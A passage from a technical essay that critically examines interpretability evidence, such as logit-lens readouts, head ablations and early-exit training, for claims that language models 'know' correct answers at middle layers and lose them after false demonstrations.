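| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The gains after wrong labels are 10.3 points for GPT-J, 2.7 for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX. Each accuracy has a published standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 2.1 points if we treat them as independent. GPT-J's gain is then about five standard errors, GPT2-XL's is little more than one, and GPT-NeoX's is less than half of one. GPT-NeoX also gains 0.5 points when the labels are right, so its small improvement may be unrelated to false demonstrations.

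The published sampling errors may be too large. A single sample of 1,000 prompts would give an error of 1.5 points, but the average covers 14 such samples, which should reduce the error to about 0.4 points. With that smaller error, GPT2-XL's gain is clear, but GPT-NeoX's could still be due to chance.

Halawi and colleagues also counted the tasks on which an earlier layer beat the output, out of 16 (the 14 datasets, the toy task and a relabelled version of one dataset). The earlier layer won on 15 tasks for GPT-J and on all 16 for Llama2-7B, but on only 11 tasks for four of the 11 models. A fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 16 about one time in ten.

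The choice of layer makes these counts look better than they are. The cut-off ranges from layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B to layer 36 in GPT2-XL, and for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX the counts and the table of averages use different cut-offs. This suggests that the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results, which favours the earlier layer because many layers can be compared with a single output. Layer 5 of Pythia-6.9B also comes before layer 9, where right and wrong labels begin to have different effects. A readout from so early a layer may contain little information about the answer. If so, a readout that beats the output shows mainly that the output fell below chance.

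### Can misreading explain GPT-J's gain?

Six of the 14 datasets have two labels, five have three, and the other three have four, six and fourteen. Guessing on all of them would give an average accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{14}\left(6\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + 5\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{14}\right) = 36.8\%.$$

GPT-J's output scores 37.4% on average, which is at chance, but noise in a readout could raise that average if the output did worse than guessing on some datasets.

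Noise alone can't account for the 47.7% average accuracy measured at GPT-J's layer 16, unless several of the layer's wins over the output on single datasets were luck. Suppose layer 16 holds exactly the same answers as the output and the logit lens misreads some of them. Layer 16 can then beat the output only on datasets where the output is below chance, and even there it can't rise above chance. It beat the output on all but one of the 14 datasets, so its average could be at most what it would get by scoring at chance on those 13 and 100% on the remaining one. If the remaining one is the dataset with fourteen labels, that average is 43.5%.

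The prompts with correct labels provide another check, because they use the same layer and lens. On these prompts, the readout scored 64.0% and the output 65.5%. If noise caused the whole drop, the lens misread about one question in twenty. At that rate, noise would add less than three points to the readout's score, even on a two-label dataset where the output got every question wrong. The lens could be noisier than this if layer 16 also held better answers than the output on these prompts, but the lens clearly reads GPT-J's layer 16 fairly well.

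Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on three models that the logit lens reads poorly: BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. Their published plot covers SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels. After demonstrations with wrong labels, accuracy peaked at 40% to 45% at an early layer and fell to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing, at the last layer. The peak is above chance, so a pull towards chance can't produce it. A tuned lens also learns to imitate the final output, which should make a difference between early and final layers harder to find. But Halawi and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, so the replication isn't independent.

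### The answer words matter

Halawi and colleagues avoid most of the mismatches in position, candidates and scoring because they read the layer and the output at the same position and compare the same labels by the same rule. They also correct the threshold at both. Without that correction, GPT-J's early readouts were much noisier and on some datasets no better than the baseline, although stopping early still beat the full model on a majority of datasets. Because of the correction, the 47.7% measures how well layer 16 ranks the questions rather than how many GPT-J would get right if it stopped there.

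The choice of answer words is a bigger concern. For SST-2, a set of film reviews, the researchers tried 15 prompt formats with different labels. The table groups the formats by label and shows whether accuracy rose and then fell after wrong labels:

| Label words | Formats | Formats with a rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" and "Negative", or "good" and "bad" | 10 | 10 |
| "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or the numbers 5 and 0 | 4 | 0 |
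| "liked" and "hated" | 1 | 0 (poor accuracy even with right labels) |

The effect appeared in every format whose labels were "Positive" and "Negative" or "good" and "bad", and in no other. One explanation is that a middle layer makes "bad" more likely after a hostile review because the word fits the tone of the text, whatever the question was. To answer "Positive review?" with "No", the model has to combine the tone with the question. If so, the middle layers of GPT-J contain the review's sentiment but not yet an answer to the question. The sentiment is still useful information, but it would be an overstatement to say that the model knew the right answer and then lost it.

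Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The early layers had no information about which letter meant what, so their readouts stayed near 50%. They still beat the output, which had copied the wrong labels and fallen below 50%. This is a pure case of the pull towards chance. The researchers use the comparison to argue that the model isn't just learning an arbitrary relabelling, since early layers do score above chance when the labels are ordinary sentiment words. That argument is fair, but it depends on the early layers scoring above chance, because scoring above the output would not have been enough.

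### Removing attention heads

A layer readout applies the output matrix to an intermediate state. In an intervention, the experimenter changes part of the model, runs the rest, and measures the final output. This applies the output matrix to a last-layer state, as in normal use, and shows whether the changed part affects the answer.

Halawi and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the late layers copy wrong labels from the examples. They set the output of these heads to zero but left the late feed-forward networks running. GPT-J's accuracy after examples with wrong labels rose from 37.4% to 47.6%, almost exactly what it reached without any late layers. Removing the late feed-forward networks instead gave only 38.0%. The gain from zeroing the heads can't be due to a readout that skips the late feed-forward networks, because those networks still processed the state.

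The other two models give weaker support. GPT2-XL rose from 42.0% to 46.1% without its late heads. GPT-NeoX fell from 45.2% to 44.4%, so this test gives no evidence that its late heads do harm.

The researchers then measured, for each attention head in GPT-J, how strongly it attended from the final question to the labels of examples in the same class, compared with the labels of other examples. In the toy task, one head attended from "beet" to the wrong label "sport", which had followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". They chose the five heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, and removed them in tests on all 14 real datasets. This shrank the gap in accuracy between prompts with right and wrong labels by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads hardly changed it. Because the researchers chose the heads on the toy task and tested them on other datasets, this result doesn't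 have the selection problem of the layer cut-offs.

Removing the five heads lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points, which is less than 5% of the 28-point gap between correct and incorrect labels, so most of the change in the gap came from better answers after incorrect labels. Removing the same heads closed 31% of the gap for prompts with random labels and 15% for prompts with half the labels wrong.

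Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output to confirm that the five heads promote the wrong label. The heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's. Random sets of five heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The contrast is convincing, but 6.5 is hard to interpret. LayerNorm scales each head's small output up to a standard size, so 6.5 is not the amount the heads add to the model's own logits.

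A related error can occur in models such as OLMo-3, which normalize the output of each attention and feed-forward part before adding it to the residual stream. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added up the contributions of all the parts of OLMo-3 along one direction without this normalization and got 3.05 times the true total. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. Checking that the parts add up to the whole would catch this error in any model.

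### The objection to setting heads to zero

If a head's output is far from zero on average, setting it to zero gives the later layers a state unlike any they received in training. Halawi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest using the head's average output instead.

In this experiment, damage to the model could be mistaken for a reduction in copying. A damaged model gives noisier answers, which lowers its accuracy after right labels and raises its accuracy after wrong ones if that was below chance. Both changes narrow the gap even if the copying continues. Two results suggest that this didn't happen in GPT-J. Removing all the late heads lowered accuracy with right labels by only 1.1 points, and removing random heads had little effect. Damage did occur elsewhere in the same experiments, as GPT-NeoX lost almost five points with right labels when it ran without its late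 feed-forward networks.

A better replacement is a value that the model produced on a different text, as in the tuned-lens tests by Belrose and colleagues. This method is called resampling ablation. For false demonstrations, an experimenter could give each late head the output it produces for the same question after correctly labelled examples. If accuracy rises, the wrong labels must have lowered it through those heads.

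### A matched comparison

To avoid the errors described so far, an experimenter should compare a middle layer with the output on the same questions, at the same token position, and with the same candidate answers and scoring rule. Each should have its own threshold, estimated on questions not used in the comparison. An experimenter who trains a readout for the middle layer should train the same kind for the last layer, on the same data. The experimenter should choose the middle layer on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another.

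The following example is invented. A model answers 1,000 two-label questions after false demonstrations. A researcher trains a probe on the right labels at every layer and reports the best layer's accuracy, 62%, next to the accuracy of the model's written answers, 38%. The table makes one correction after another:

| Correction | Middle layer | Output | Gap | Share of the first gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
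| None | 62% | 38% | 24 points | |
| Score the output on the two labels instead of its text | 62% | 42% | 20 points | 4 points |
| Correct the output's threshold | 62% | 47% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Train the same probe on the last layer | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 7 points |
| Choose the middle layer on separate questions | 59% | 54% | 5 points | 3 points |

Differences in measurement made up 19 of the 24 points. The order of the corrections affects how much each one removes, but not the final gap. For example, a probe sets its own threshold, so training one on the last layer first would mean that correcting the threshold afterwards removes nothing more.

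Because the same questions go to both layers, we can count the ones on which they differ. Suppose the middle layer alone is right on 120 questions and the last layer alone on 70. The difference is 50 questions, or 5 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{120 + 70 - 50^2/1000}}{1000} = 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would give 2.2 points and make the same gap look much less certain.

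The AUROC should appear beside the accuracy. If the AUROC is 0.62 at the middle layer and 0.57 at the last, the middle-layer probe also ranks the questions better. If it is the same at both layers, the remaining 5-point difference in accuracy comes from the probes' thresholds.

Testing whether the model used the answers that probes recover requires an intervention, such as replacing the outputs of late attention heads. A 5-point gap between probes, even if real, isn't enough. If the replacement raises the model's own threshold-corrected accuracy from 47% to 51%, late attention was lowering that accuracy by about 4 points.

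### Checking the instruments

Reblitz-Richardson recommends testing a measurement on a case with a known result before trusting it on an unknown one. One score in that work measured how much of a direction lies within the part of the hidden state that represents moral content. At the position where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse a request, directions known to carry moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions reached 0.557. So a low score at that position couldn't show that moral content was absent. For layer readouts, the trivial colour questions that Wiegreffe and colleagues used can serve as the known case.

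Interventions need a similar control. When Reblitz-Richardson pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B along a direction associated with harmfulness, no replies changed between refusal and compliance. Pushes of the same size in random directions flipped many replies, up to 83% of the borderline ones. Had the harmfulness direction flipped a third of the replies, an experimenter who hadn't tested random directions might have mistaken this for an effect specific to that direction.

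Comparing two models at the same layer can also mislead. On one measure of how refusal responds to added or removed harmful content, Llama and OLMo differed by 1.03 at layer 16 but by only 0.26 at layer 12. Llama's decision was already fixed by layer 16, so changing the content there came too late to affect it. Claims that one model "overthinks" more than another can mislead too, because GPT-J and GPT-NeoX may form their answers at different depths.

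These lessons come from one research programme about refusal, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. The paper also includes only the errors someone noticed, so we can't tell from it how many remain.

### When two readouts agree

A second readout method can confirm the first if the two have different weaknesses. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, the logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6% of steps at the middle layers, and only Patchscopes detected a commitment on the rest. The paper describes the logit lens as conservative, but the figures would be the same if the lens never detected a commitment at those layers.

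A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each method detects a commitment. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a lens that never detects a commitment, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 75.6%, so kappa is 0. The study doesn't report the counts needed to distinguish this case from a working lens that detects few commitments.

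The same study trained a tuned lens on 30 examples and compared its verdicts with the logit lens's on four combinations of model and test. The verdicts matched on at least 99.2% of the steps. This agreement doesn't rule out an error common to both lenses, because they share an output matrix and a tuned lens usually starts out identical to the logit lens. Training on only 30 examples may not have moved it far from that starting point.

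The study's intervention has a different weakness. It subtracts the answer token's direction $d$ from the hidden state:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

A strength of $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely, and higher values push the state the opposite way. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, answers to up to 55% of 20 planning questions switched between right and wrong. At strengths of 5 and 10, some replies broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word. A broken reply to a question the model had answered correctly also counts as a switch, so some of the 55% may come from this breakdown.

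### Wrong in the middle and right at the end

Late layers can also improve answers. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and found that their middle layers often favour a wrong answer, which the late layers then correct. The test used 278 pairs of short texts, with each pair differing only in a detail that reverses the right answer. An invented example is "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open", with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. The models' final outputs were right on at least 97% of the pairs.

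At each layer, Deng used the logit lens to measure how far "yes" leads "no" in each text and subtracted one lead from the other:

$$D_\ell = \big[z_\ell(\text{yes}\mid a) - z_\ell(\text{no}\mid a)\big] - \big[z_\ell(\text{yes}\mid b) - z_\ell(\text{no}\mid b)\big]$$

A constant preference for "yes" adds the same amount to both leads and cancels out, so this measure needs no threshold correction. For each pair, Deng recorded the largest move in the wrong direction between 25% and 90% of the way through the model, and called it the wrong-dip. Even if the layers have no preference and the readout only fluctuates around zero, the wrong-dip will be well below zero, because it is the lowest of twenty or so readings.

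Deng therefore checked the dip with two tuned lenses. The dip shrank with a lens trained on the same kind of text, but returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to make the late correction itself, as we would expect of a lens trained to match the final output.

A more direct test inserted the middle hidden states into a neutral prompt, as Patchscopes does. In the larger Qwen2.5 models, the inserted states made the model produce wrong words. In Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with this method. The two values may not be on quite the same scale, but most of the apparent early error in Llama seems to have come from the lens.

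Deng also weakened the last 15% of the layers. With their contribution set to zero, Qwen2.5-7B still got 95% of the pairs right, down from 98%. In the third of pairs with the deepest dips, 11% of the answers changed, compared with none in the third with the shallowest. Part of this result is true by construction, because switching off the last 15% of the layers is the same as applying the logit lens at 85% depth, which lies within the range where Deng measures the dip. The model's answer has to change on any pair that the lens gets wrong at that depth.

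The compression tests are better evidence because they don't repeat the readout. Deng replaced the weights of late layers in small Qwen models with simpler approximations. Pairs with large dips were then three to seven times as likely to fail as pairs with small ones. Rounding all the model's weights to 8 bits also caused some failures, but the dip didn't predict them. So late layers seem to correct particular answers, at least in these models.

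The answer format also affected these results. On 96 longer stories, Llama-3-8B got 54% of the pairs right when it wrote out A or B, and 85% when Deng scored the full text of the options. Dips were about five times as large with the full text as with the letters. Deng's single-author preprint uses mostly artificial texts and single training runs, so its figures need replication.

Other recent work finds the opposite change. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that models that take images as input often have the right answer at an intermediate layer and later replace it with one suggested by the text. It proposes mixing that layer's logits into the output. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at confident answers, up to 500 right and 500 wrong per model. Under the logit lens, both kinds settled on their final token only after about 85% of the layers, the wrong ones slightly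 later. A late change in the top token is therefore normal for right answers too, and isn't by itself evidence that the late layers made the answer worse.

### Models trained for early exit

Some developers train a model's middle layers to be read through its output matrix. *LayerSkip* (2024) applies the matrix to intermediate layers during training and penalizes wrong predictions there. It also skips layers at random, so that the model doesn't depend on all of them. *BitSkip* (2025), which uses the same approach in a small 12-layer model, writes the penalty as

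$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exit}} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \bar{w}_\ell\,\text{CE}\big(h_\ell W_U,\; y\big), \qquad \bar{w}_\ell \propto \frac{1}{\ell+1},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, or the negative log-probability of the token $y$ that actually comes next. The target is the real text and not the model's final output, so a middle layer has no reason to imitate errors that later layers make. With such a model, a low score at layer 6 can't be put down to a readout that never fitted the layer.

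The training also affects both the middle layers and the output that the experimenter compares. In BitSkip, the first layer gets 32% of the weight in this penalty and the last layer less than 3%. LayerSkip reports that penalizing every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. It therefore applies the penalty to a few layers at a time, or adds layers gradually, starting from the last. If a middle layer does almost as well as the output in such a model, this may be partly because training made the middle layer more accurate and the output less accurate. The result is little evidence about a model like GPT-J, which had no such training.

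A model can also tolerate missing layers without having readable ones. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) compared several ways of skipping layers at random during training. Models trained with more skipping generally performed better both with layers missing and with early exit, where the model answers from an early layer. But the schedule that gave the best results with some middle layers removed gave poor results with early exit. An experiment that removes a few layers without harm therefore doesn't show that the output matrix can read the layers before them.

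Early exit may be becoming less useful for ordinary models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) finds that newer models are less suited to it than older ones. It scores each layer by combining the share of layers skipped, $(L-\ell)/L$, with that layer's similarity to the last layer. This score makes sense for saving computation, but it would penalize a middle layer for differing from the last layer even where the middle layer is right and the output is wrong.
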